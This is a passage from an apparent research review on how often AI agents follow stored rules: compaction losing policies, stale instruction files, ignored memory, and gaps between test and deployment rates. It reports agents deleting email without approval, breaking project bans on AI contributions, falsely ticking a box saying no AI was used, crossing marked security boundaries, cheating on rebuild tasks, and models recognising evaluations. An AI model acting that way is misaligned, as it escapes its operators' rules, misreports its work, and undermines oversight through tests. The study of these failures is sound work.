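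Compliance also tended to fall within a session. The odds of compliance were about 5.6% lower with each additional function, so an agent that starts at 70% compliance would be at about 57% ten functions later. McMillan noticed this while exploring the data and had not planned to test it. The decline was not steady, and it varied by task. Compliance fell steeply when the agent built an analytics dashboard but showed no overall trend when it added a login system. The decline still doesn't fit well with the idea that requirements persist while prohibitions decay, because the "@tracked" rule is a requirement, and each function that follows it leaves an example in the session for the agent to copy.

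A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, complied in 82% of functions under the standard file. That rate excludes 38 of its 150 trials, in which it asked a clarifying question and wrote no code, so the choice of denominator can affect the comparison. McMillan does not attribute the higher figure to the model, because it also ran on a different version of Claude Code with a different reasoning setting.

In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) found a similar level of compliance with more varied rules, using 300 software tasks from 12 repositories. Compliance was 67.0% with the rules in the prompt alone and 50.3% when a language model reviewed the work and gave feedback. It rose to 88.3% with *ContextCov*, which turns the rules into programs that intercept forbidden commands and inspect the code for forbidden patterns. If a rule forbids the command "npm run compile", for instance, the program blocks it and returns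 an error that names the rule, so the agent can correct itself. The 67.0% figure is the closer estimate for an agent that has only the written rules, but it covers only rules specific enough to enforce, since Sharma set aside vague ones.

Few teams seem to have controls of this sort behind their written rules. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) compared the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls, such as permission settings that block an action. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close a match Yan required. That range covers only the rules the extraction method caught, which were about two thirds of those eligible. When a rule has no matching control, compliance depends on the model unless the team has built its own check.

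### When following the file is the mistake

All of these rates depend on the evaluator knowing what counts as compliance. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) shows how two clear rules can make that uncertain. Dhuri gave four coding agents the same 278-word rules file in small repositories and scored their work with hidden tests. One rule required them to implement exactly what each task asked. Another required an idempotency key, an identifier that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice, on any operation that a caller might retry. Some tasks involved such operations but did not mention a key.

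Three agents left the key out, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points compared with runs without the file. Codex CLI added the key, and its pass rate fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because the hidden tests never sent one. Dhuri accepts that Codex CLI's interpretation was defensible, because the file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. A scorer who checked only the rule about keys would have marked Codex CLI as compliant and the other three agents as violators. The fall comes from only six of the 12 repositories that Codex CLI worked on, each run once per condition.

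Dhuri also built situations that tempted three of the agents to cross a security boundary, for example by using a service route marked "do not use". In 90 runs, a filter outside the model blocked forbidden requests. The agents attempted a crossing in five of these runs, three without the rules file and two with it, and all five involved OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. These are too few attempts to show whether the file had any effect. Because of an error in the run script, the filter was active in every run where an agent had the rules file and could send a forbidden request. The study therefore didn't measure how often agents with the file would have succeeded without the filter.

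A rule can also be clear but out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 Python projects in which the instruction file described one convention and the existing code used another. In one, the file specified "print" for reporting messages, although every module had moved to a logging library. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project. Across 160 runs with only the project's file, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file.

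Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. In another 160 runs, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file. The sentence gave existing code precedence over documentation, and the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

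Scoring these agents only against the project file would give about 90% in the first set of runs and a very low score in the second, even though in the second they did what the user asked. The test therefore needs an order of priority for sources that disagree. Xu and Wu also distinguish a rule such as "Run the tests before you commit" from a description such as "We use print for progress messages", which an agent can check against the code. They tested only descriptions, so the 90.1% does not apply to rules that the code cannot contradict.

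They attribute the result to how the two sources reach the model. The harness supplies the instruction file as an instruction, but the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool, and developers train models to give tool output less authority so that hidden text in a file cannot take over the agent. If that is right, Gamage's result is also harder to interpret, because the policy in that test arrived as tool output too, although the user had told the agent to acknowledge it. The agent might follow the same rules more reliably if they were in a system prompt.

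### Facts in memory that agents do not use

When rules are kept in a memory store, an agent may also retrieve the right entry but ignore it. The closest measurement is in *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026), which tested whether agents use facts from earlier sessions. In a typical customer support case, the agent and a customer agree on a partial refund in one session and change the amount in another. In a later session, the agent must issue the refund, and the latest amount appears only in its memory.

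When the memory system retrieved entries by similarity of meaning, the latest value was in the agent's input in 55 of these episodes. The agent, running gpt-4.1-mini, acted on it in 30 of them. The ignore rate, Mishra and Mishra's term for the remaining share, was 25 / 55 = 45%. If the episodes were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 33% to 58%, but they come from groups that share customers and facts, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

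Retrieval often returned the old value next to the new one with nothing to show which was more recent, so in some of these cases the agent may have considered both and picked the wrong one, rather than ignoring the new one. That would still be an application failure, but dating each entry might fix it. Confusion over dates doesn't explain all the failures, though. When agents received complete transcripts of the earlier sessions and had to combine several facts, they left up to half of those facts unused.

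The measured rate is also an upper bound. A script counted a value as used only if it appeared in the agent's tool calls. A person reviewed 100 episodes and agreed with the script on 93. In the other seven, the reviewer judged that the agent had used the value, typically in a different format.

The study tests facts, not policies, and the ignore rate for policies could be higher or lower. An agent needs the amount to issue the right refund, so the task gives it a reason to look for that fact, but it can often complete a task without consulting a rule about who must approve refunds. But a rule written as a command may influence a model more than a number in an old note does. Measuring the ignore rate for policies would require using the same design with standing rules in the memory store and counting how often the agent retrieved the right rule and broke it.

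## Tests of whether a stored rule reaches the decision

Tests that keep the policy in the agent's input cannot measure how often it would be missing in ordinary use, or what the agent would do without it. Other experiments let the harness compact the history, vary where the rule sits, or leave the agent to find the rule in a file. They measure failures of the rule to reach the agent's decision, and some also measure the violations that follow.

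### The same request before and after compaction

Chen's *Governance Decay* introduces ConstraintRot, a benchmark that compares an agent's responses to the same request with the rule in view and after compaction. Each episode has five steps.

1. A policy turn states a rule, such as never sending email outside the company.
2. A long stretch of harmless work fills the context.
3. The harness compacts the history into a short summary.
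4. The user asks for something that would break the rule, such as emailing a document to an outside address. The request includes all the necessary details, so an agent that declines isn't doing so for lack of information.
5. The agent replies with one tool call, and a script checks its arguments for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient outside the allowed domain.

Chen ran seven models on nine rules, three times each, for 189 episodes per condition. In the control condition the harness skips the compaction, and in the no-policy condition nobody states the rule. Four other conditions test attacks on the summary and a defence, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The table gives violation rates for the three conditions without an attack or a defence.

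| Model | No policy | Policy in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The agents did much better with the policy in view than agents do in most tests that keep the policy in view. Each episode has a single rule and a request that plainly conflicts with it, so the agent doesn't have to keep track of its place in a procedure or notice that a rule has become relevant. Zero violations in 189 episodes doesn't prove that the true rate is zero.

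Agents that never received a rule took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, so a harness that deleted every rule might not raise the violation rate much above that. If agents always obeyed a rule they could see, and otherwise behaved as in the no-policy condition, a violation rate of 30% would mean that the rule was missing in about 64% of episodes (30 / 47). DeepSeek broke rules in 16 of 27 episodes after compaction, compared with 10 of 27 with no policy. Chen suggests that a summary can drop the rule while making the pending task look normal, but the difference could be chance.

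Almost all of the increase came from rules specific to an organisation. Compaction raised violations by 67 percentage points for a rule that email must be in English, 62 for a ban on outside email, 43 for a $100 spending limit and 33 for a rule about which region to deploy in. The increase was 14 points for running a destructive command on a production database, 10 for reading a private login key, and zero for disclosing a customer's social security number or switching off audit logging. Models often refuse such acts without any instruction, so these smaller increases don't show that summaries preserve safety rules better than organisation-specific ones.

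The 30% also depends on the length of the summary, which Chen kept short. In a separate test, cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23% and raised violations from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction raised violations more, from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

### Which summaries lose the rule

GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction in the main test. Either it behaves cautiously or it writes summaries that keep the rule. To find out which, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows violation rates for the five organisation-specific rules, with 15 runs per cell.

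| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record evidently came from its own summaries, since it broke the rule in more than half of the runs when it acted on DeepSeek's. The acting model matters too. DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of runs when using its own summaries, while Claude broke it in only 33% when using the same summaries. Chen therefore overstates the result in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent.

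Models also differ in what they keep on much longer tasks. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents up to six hours to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The task prompt had three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Whenever the context filled up, the agent summarised its own work, and a judge model checked which rules the summary still stated. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted 0.51 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex's 2.73. The summaries omitted rules even though the summarisation prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

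With the models pooled, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 at the first compaction to 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the one before, so a dropped rule cannot be recovered. But part of the rise is probably due to differences in which runs reached the later compactions. At the lowest compaction threshold, the two GPT models averaged 15 and 28 compactions per run and Claude about five, so the later figures come mainly from the models that lose more rules.

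Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, from which a model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judge model. Summaries dropped 6% of descriptions of what to build, 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of statements of what the agent should leave alone. The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task, which doesn't include prohibitions. They did not check whether the agents went on to break the dropped constraints.

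Other tests have found much heavier losses than in the real sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, where 81% of constraints survived. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted user constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens and compacted the histories with several models and methods. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. They also tested 126 constraints already present in GitHub issues given to coding agents, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those.

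The two studies used different summarisers and different histories. Wang and colleagues mostly used open-weight models, whereas the real sessions came from Claude Code. Wang and colleagues also built each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a rule from the first conversation could easily have looked obsolete. On their 220,000-token histories, GPT-5.4-mini alone kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98% of the constraints, depending on the test.

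In one set of tool-use histories, retention of constraints reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew. With most of the summarising models, constraints also survived more often when the user stated them late in the session. Emphasis helped somewhat. With OpenClaw's summarisation prompt, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b kept 24% of plainly worded constraints and 38% of those introduced with the words "This is an important constraint".

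### Storage location as a cause

Chen put the same rules in different places before compacting the history. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool result. It did not rise when the rule was in the system message, because the harness did not compact that message.

In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro tested the effect of location as histories outgrow the available space. The pressure on that space is

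ρ = D / B,

where D is the number of tokens of history and other data that compete for a place in the input, and B is the number of tokens available for them. B is smaller than the advertised context window. Suppose the window holds 32,000 tokens. System text, tool descriptions and the final request take 6,000, the harness reserves 4,000 for the reply, and the active policies need 2,000. That leaves 20,000. A history of 10,000 tokens then gives ρ = 0.5. A history of 30,000 gives ρ = 1.5, and the harness has to cut or condense a third of it.

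Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded histories from two agent frameworks at different values of ρ. AutoGen supplied 1,672 decision points from customer service tasks, and OpenHands supplied 324 from coding tasks. The OpenHands points come from only five conversations, which limits their variety. The original histories were far from filling the budget, and the replay raised the pressure artificially. At each value of ρ, the policy was either in protected system state or in an early message in the ordinary history.

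The policy reached the decision state every time when it was stored in protected state. The table shows how often it did so when it was stored in the ordinary history, for five context managers (the components that decide what to keep).

| Context manager | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.5 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, message buffer | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| AutoGen, token limit | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
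| AutoGen, head and tail | 43% | 26% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| OpenHands, rolling | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarising | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two other managers, one from each framework, kept the policy at every level because they cut nothing, even when the history exceeded the budget. In a live system, that input might not fit in the model's context window.

The replay uses token counts, not the text of the histories. The zeros for the summarising manager therefore appear to mark where summarising starts, and give little evidence of what a real summary would contain. Summaries sometimes kept the rule in Chen's tests and in those of Salle and colleagues, so a live system would probably lose rules less abruptly.

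The two papers report different results for methods that keep the beginning and end of a history and cut the middle. Chen found no violations with such a method, compared with a 38% violation rate for one that kept only recent turns. In Santos-Grueiro's AutoGen replay, the head-and-tail manager lost the policy at most decision points even at low pressure. The results probably differ because Chen's rule was in the oldest turn, which the method always keeps, while Santos-Grueiro put the rule in an early message that could fall outside the protected head. Neither version would protect a rule that a user adds partway through a session.

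Chen also reproduced the effect with components from existing frameworks, in 20 runs each. AutoGen's message buffer always dropped the rule, and DeepSeek broke it in every run. With LangMem, a memory library from LangChain, GLM broke the rule in 70% of runs, although GLM's own summaries had protected it in the main test. Changing a library can therefore change an organisation's violation rate even if the model and the policy stay the same.

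Protected storage can also run out of room. Santos-Grueiro tested overload in 48 simulated cases. In 25 of them, a harness that restated the active policies without checking whether they fit called the model with an incomplete set. When the harness checked first, it stopped in all 25 cases instead of calling the model.

### Missing rules that led to no violation

The replay measured only whether the policy arrived. Santos-Grueiro tested what agents do when it does not arrive by running five models through 90 tasks with neutral requests, such as resolving a ticket or finishing maintenance. No agent proposed an unsafe action. Sixty runs finished safely, 21 produced malformed output and 9 ended in an unnecessary refusal.

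The policy was absent or damaged in only 20 of the 90 runs, so only those 20 are evidence about what happens without it. None of them had a violation, which is compatible with a true rate above 10%. The observed rate is still far below that in Chen's no-policy condition, where agents took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes.

The requests probably account for much of the difference. Chen's user asks for the forbidden act, whereas an agent can complete Santos-Grueiro's neutral tasks without it. A supplementary experiment in *Ghost in the Context*, in which agents handled cloud access and document exports, is consistent with this explanation. With the policy in view, the agents committed no violations in 96 runs. With the policy cut from the history, they committed 5 in 48 runs with a neutral request and 11 in 48 runs with a request that conflicted with the policy. The counts are small,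 and Santos-Grueiro does not treat the result as causal evidence.

The agents may also have picked up the policy from the tool descriptions, which contained an indirect cue about it in all 90 runs. In the supplementary document tasks, for example, one tool was an export that removed confidential fields, and its name alone suggests that some content should stay private. Chen's tools had names such as "send_email" and "purchase", which give no hint of a domain restriction or a $100 limit.

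The type of rule also matters. Many of Santos-Grueiro's policies concern secrets, deletions or access controls, and a model may be careful with those even without the stored rule, as with the safety norms in Chen's test. An agent would not know from general caution that its employer requires approval for a $150 purchase.

Both papers can be right, because how often an agent breaks a rule missing from its input depends on the rule, the request and whatever else the input contains. An operator who relied on either paper's figure could badly misestimate the harm from stored rules that don't reach the decision. It would be better to test the agent on the operator's own typical requests with the policy removed, and count how often it breaks the operator's rules.

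### Rules that agents never open

A rule can also be missing because the agent never loaded it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four coding agents 106 issues to fix in 49 open-source projects. Each project had a written rule about AI contributions. Some projects banned them, and others required contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks or leave a particular step to a human. Many of the rules were in ordinary project files, such as the contributor guide.

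The researchers counted how often agents looked up the rule on their own, excluding runs in which the harness loaded it automatically. The agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). In 242 of the 248 violations, the agent had never opened the file, although it was available on disk.

An agent that never opened the file containing a rule may still have known about the rule. The researchers copied each project's pull request template, a form that contributors fill in, into the agent's workspace, and some templates mention AI. Some agents ticked a box on the template stating that no AI had been used.

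The unopened file does not explain all 242 violations either. Yang and colleagues repeated the tasks with the relevant clause quoted in a file that the harness loads automatically. The table compares compliance with and without the quotation, on about 25 to 30 runs per cell.

| Agent's model | Disclose AI use | Run required checks | Decline banned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% → 77% | 42% → 42% | 0% → 0% |
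| GPT-5.5 | 40% → 76% | 92% → 92% | 0% → 10% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% → 60% | 4% → 8% | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% → 20% | 54% → 46% | 0% → 0% |

For three of the models, many disclosure failures disappeared when the harness supplied the rule. Quoting the rule hardly changed how often the models ran the checks. GPT-5.5 usually ran them without being told to, and GPT-5.3-Codex usually skipped them either way.

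Agents rarely followed bans, even when they had the text. After the unaided runs, the researchers told agents which clause they had broken and asked them to withdraw the contribution. They withdrew it in 13 of 117 cases. The agents may have put the user's request for a fix ahead of the project's rule. Better retrieval would turn most of these carriage failures into application failures, but would not prevent the violations.

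### Removing and restoring the rule

Runs in which the rule disappears tend to contain more violations, but a summary that loses the rule may also be worse in other ways. Chen reports violation rates of 0% in the 90 episodes where the rule survived and 38% in the 315 where it was dropped. Two thirds of the 405 episodes came from two conditions in which an attacker's text was meant to make the summary lose the rule, and the rest used ordinary compaction, so the 38% is not an estimate for ordinary compaction alone.

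Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast without an attacker, in an experiment modelled on Yue's inbox. An agent running gpt-oss-120b reviewed email under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with OpenClaw's summarisation prompt. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not approve any deletions.

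The agent deleted nothing before compaction in all 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 of them. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost it (37%). The sessions came from 20 random seeds with five versions of the scripted message, so they are not 100 independent trials. The results make Yue's explanation more plausible but cannot confirm what her own agent received.

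Wang and colleagues then reran the sessions from the same summaries, with the instruction restated in the user's next message. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so more than half of the effect depended on the missing instruction. Other changes in the summaries may explain the deletions that remained in 13% of sessions. In one session, the summary had turned a request for deletion suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam email, which would conflict with a restated rule.

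Chen ran a similar test on GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule when given an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens that still contained the rule, so the length of the history did not cause the violations. When the harness reinserted the exact rule after every compaction, none of the seven models in the main test broke it.

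These interventions show that losing a rule can cause violations when a later request calls for a forbidden action. Restoring the rule does not always prevent them, and the 0% in Chen's test may not carry over to harder tasks. In another supplementary experiment, Santos-Grueiro ran six commercial models on seven kinds of office and technical work. The models proposed forbidden actions in 28.0% of runs when the harness only truncated the history, and in 13.7% when it restated the exact policy at the end of the input.

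A violation may also cause a carriage failure. In the program-rebuilding tests by Salle and colleagues, cheating began before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in the input. The researchers suggest that an agent in the middle of something forbidden has little incentive to restate the rule in its summary. An investigator who finds both a violation and a carriage failure in a log therefore has to establish which came first.

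## Why a test rate is not a deployment rate

The tests in the last two sections measure how often agents break rules under conditions that a tester chose. In deployment, those conditions depend on the users, the operator and the harness, so the violation rate could be much lower or higher. For example, Chen's 30% violation rate after compaction does not mean that 30% of real sessions with a compaction end in a violation.

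### Conditions that the tester sets

Every episode in Chen's benchmark ends with a request for something the rule forbids. Many real sessions never include such a request, and the agents in Santos-Grueiro's neutral tasks proposed nothing unsafe.

Tests built from difficult requests can even fail to show whether a rate is rising or falling. OpenAI makes some of its safety tests from real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.) used the results of these tests to predict whether kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common with each new model. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the tests predicted the direction correctly in only seven of them. Predictions from a representative sample of ordinary conversations were correct in 12.

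Testers also decide how severely to compact the history. Chen kept summaries short to match guidance for production systems, and cites practitioners who compact at as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. An agent with a much larger limit may finish most of its sessions without compacting. But Chen's main test compacted the history only once, whereas an agent in a long real session may compact it many times and lose more rules.

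Where the rule is stored matters just as much. Compaction had no effect in Chen's tests when the rule was in the system message, so an operator who keeps every policy there should see little of this problem. Santos-Grueiro explicitly declines to estimate how often real applications keep policies in history that the harness can cut.

Santos-Grueiro measured how full the input was in the released traces before raising the pressure artificially. Overflow begins at a pressure of 1. The AutoGen traces had a median pressure of 0.008 and a maximum of 0.044, and the OpenHands traces had a median of 0.054 and a maximum of 0.113. To overflow, the fullest AutoGen input would have had to contain about 23 times as much history, and the fullest OpenHands input about nine times as much. The replay started at a pressure of 0.5, more than four times the highest in either set.

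These low figures are not deployment estimates either, because the traces come from benchmark tasks, which may be much shorter than a job like sorting Yue's inbox. Low pressure also does not prevent rule loss in every harness. AutoGen's message buffer usually lost the rule even at the lowest pressure in the replay, presumably because it limits the number of messages rather than their length.

Other public data cannot supply a deployment rate. Santos-Grueiro examined four collections of agent runs and tasks, with about 53,000 records in total. None combines production traffic with a record of who issued each policy, how the harness built each input, and which policies were in that input when the agent acted.

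### Simulated users

In many agent tests, a language model plays the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customers in 165 tau-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

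The simulated customers tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, while people gave less information and complained more. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite, compared with 15% for people, and 1% were short, compared with 29% for people. In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told a simulator to behave more like the human participants. Some of its habits became more human, but the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

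Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people complete 18 of the benchmark's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. On tasks that GPT-4o had failed every time with a simulated user, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded in only 39.0% of these conversations. Chance may explain part of the improvement on the hardest tasks, because the researchers classified them after only five simulated runs. A task with a true success rate of 30.8% would fail five times in a row about 16% of the time.

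The success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time with one model and 75.9% with another. With real users, its success rate was 50.6% for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for those who spoke African American Vernacular English.

Both studies measured task success, which is a poor guide to policy violations. An angry customer might pressure an agent into a forbidden refund or leave before the agent does anything wrong. Tests with simulated users could therefore overstate or understate the violation rate in deployment.

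Tests of coding agents have a similar problem, because they usually provide complete instructions at the start. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had opted into logging, and found that real users often correct the agent, make vague requests or change their goals partway through. In such sessions, a user may state or change a rule after the agent has started work.

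### Graders that make mistakes

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those scored as passes.

These percentages are not error rates for the grader, because a customer may be satisfied with a refund that the policy forbids, and the grader would still be right to fail the agent. However, the benchmark requires one exact final database state, so it also fails an agent that solves the problem in another acceptable way. Zhou and colleagues add that later audits found faulty tasks and scoring in this version of tau-bench. These faults affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between people and simulators, because both groups had the same tasks and grader.

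Checking whether a summary kept a rule can also produce errors. Chen had three models judge 81 compacted histories, and pairs of judges agreed on 62% to 83% of them. One judge labelled the rule as dropped in every history, so the majority vote counted a rule as kept only when both other judges did. Losing the rule was still linked to breaking it. Agents violated the rule in 40% of the 63 episodes where the majority judged it dropped, and in none of the other 18.

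### Models that recognise a test

A model may act differently if it can tell that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model scored highest.

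Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, because the question told them to look for tests. Models still seem to distinguish tests from deployment without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

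Sources agree less about whether recognising a test changes what models do. OpenAI states that this recognition has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. These findings are compatible, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The 2026 paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

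Li and colleagues point out that the bias could make the measured failure rate too low or too high. A model that suspects a test might follow the email rule more carefully than usual, or it might send the forbidden email because it assumes the recipient does not exist. There seems to be no published estimate of either effect on stored policies.

### Models and harnesses that change

A test result applies to a particular model and harness, and operators often replace both. Williams and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic, and the rates of 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The harness can matter as much as the model. In Chen's tests, for example, GLM performed much worse with DeepSeek's summaries.

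A mismatch between the test environment and the live one can cause larger errors than outdated requests. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour after release by having it respond to conversations from GPT-5.2's users. Their worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model runs a pointless web search as if the search tool were a calculator. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and live environments. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

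### From a test result to a number of sessions

Suppose an operator wants to know how many sessions end in a violation after compaction has removed a rule. The calculation in the table shows how much the answer depends on the missing field data. The last percentage, 38%, comes from Chen's test, and the others are assumptions.

| Step | Assumed share | Sessions left | With three shares tripled | Sessions left |
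|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | | 100,000 | | 100,000 |
| The harness compacts the history | 10% | 10,000 | 30% | 30,000 |
| The rule is in the part it can compact | 20% | 2,000 | 60% | 18,000 |
| The summary drops the rule | 50% | 1,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| A triggering request follows | 5% | 50 | 15% | 1,350 |
| The agent breaks the rule | 38% | 19 | 38% | 513 |

The same test result gives 19 sessions per 100,000 under the original assumptions and 513 under the higher ones. Dividing each of the three original shares by three would give fewer than one.

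Uncertainty about the test result has a much smaller effect than uncertainty about the three shares. If Chen's 315 episodes were independent, a 95% interval for the 38% would run from about 33% to 43%, which corresponds to 16 to 22 sessions. Even if agents broke the rule every time, the original assumptions would give only 50 sessions, fewer than the 57 that result from keeping the 38% and tripling one of the shares.

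Published studies help with only one of the assumptions, the share of constraints that summaries drop. Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 19% of user constraints in real coding sessions, and Wang and colleagues found an average of 83% in their tests. Replacing the assumed 50% with these figures gives 7 and 32 sessions. The tests do not measure how often real sessions compact, where operators keep their rules, or how often a triggering request follows. Operators have to measure these in their own deployments.

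Each share must also be measured only among the sessions left from the row above. Sessions that undergo compaction are long, so they probably contain more requests of every kind. If an operator finds triggering requests in 5% of all sessions, the share among sessions that have lost the rule is probably higher.

The total excludes violations in sessions where compaction did not remove the rule. Under the original assumptions, there are 99,000 such sessions. If 5% of them included a triggering request and the agent broke a visible rule in 1% of those, there would be about 50 more violations, over twice the number from compaction. Chen found no violations in 189 episodes with the rule in view, but a true rate of 1% would produce that result about 15% of the time.

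### What tests can do that logs cannot

Under the same assumptions, a log of 100,000 sessions would contain only 50 in which the agent lost the rule and then received a triggering request. Chen's experiments produced 315 such episodes. Collecting 315 from logs would take about 630,000 sessions, and someone would still have to find them. For a rare condition, a test may be the only practical way to estimate how often agents break the rule once the condition occurs.

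A tester can also repeat an episode with one thing changed, as Chen did by restoring the missing rule to a summary. A log shows only what the agent did without the rule. A test rate, like any rate per opportunity, also remains useful if the condition becomes more common in real traffic.

Operators can use tests to compare models before deploying them, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ranked models by how often a judge found a problem in their responses to 10,000 public chat prompts. They compared this ranking with results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in synthetic scenarios. For the 11 models in both, the rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. By contrast, OpenAI's difficult prompts were little better than chance at predicting whether a particular problem would become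 more common in the next version. Tests may therefore be better at ranking very different models overall than at tracking one behaviour from version to version, though neither comparison involved stored policies.

### Reweighting a test to field conditions

When a test covers the right conditions in the wrong proportions, an evaluator can reweight the results. The field rate is

R = Σ w_c × r_c,

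where w_c is the share of field opportunities that occur under condition c, and r_c is the violation rate that the test found under that condition.

McMillan's coding agent, for example, omitted the required comment from 16% of functions when it built a button and from 55% when it reorganised a sidebar. A test with equal numbers of functions from each task would give a violation rate of 35.5%. If 90% of a team's functions came from work like the sidebar task, its expected rate would be

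0.10 × 16% + 0.90 × 55% = 51.1%.

If 90% came from work like the button task, the rate would be 19.9%. The same test would understate violations in one case and overstate them in the other.

Reweighting is valid only if, under the same condition, an opportunity in the field is about as likely to end in a violation as one in the test. The model, harness and rule therefore have to match, and the conditions have to capture anything else that strongly affects the rate, such as session length. The evaluator must measure the weights in the field and use the same definition of a violation there as in the test. The test must also include every condition that makes up a meaningful share of field opportunities.

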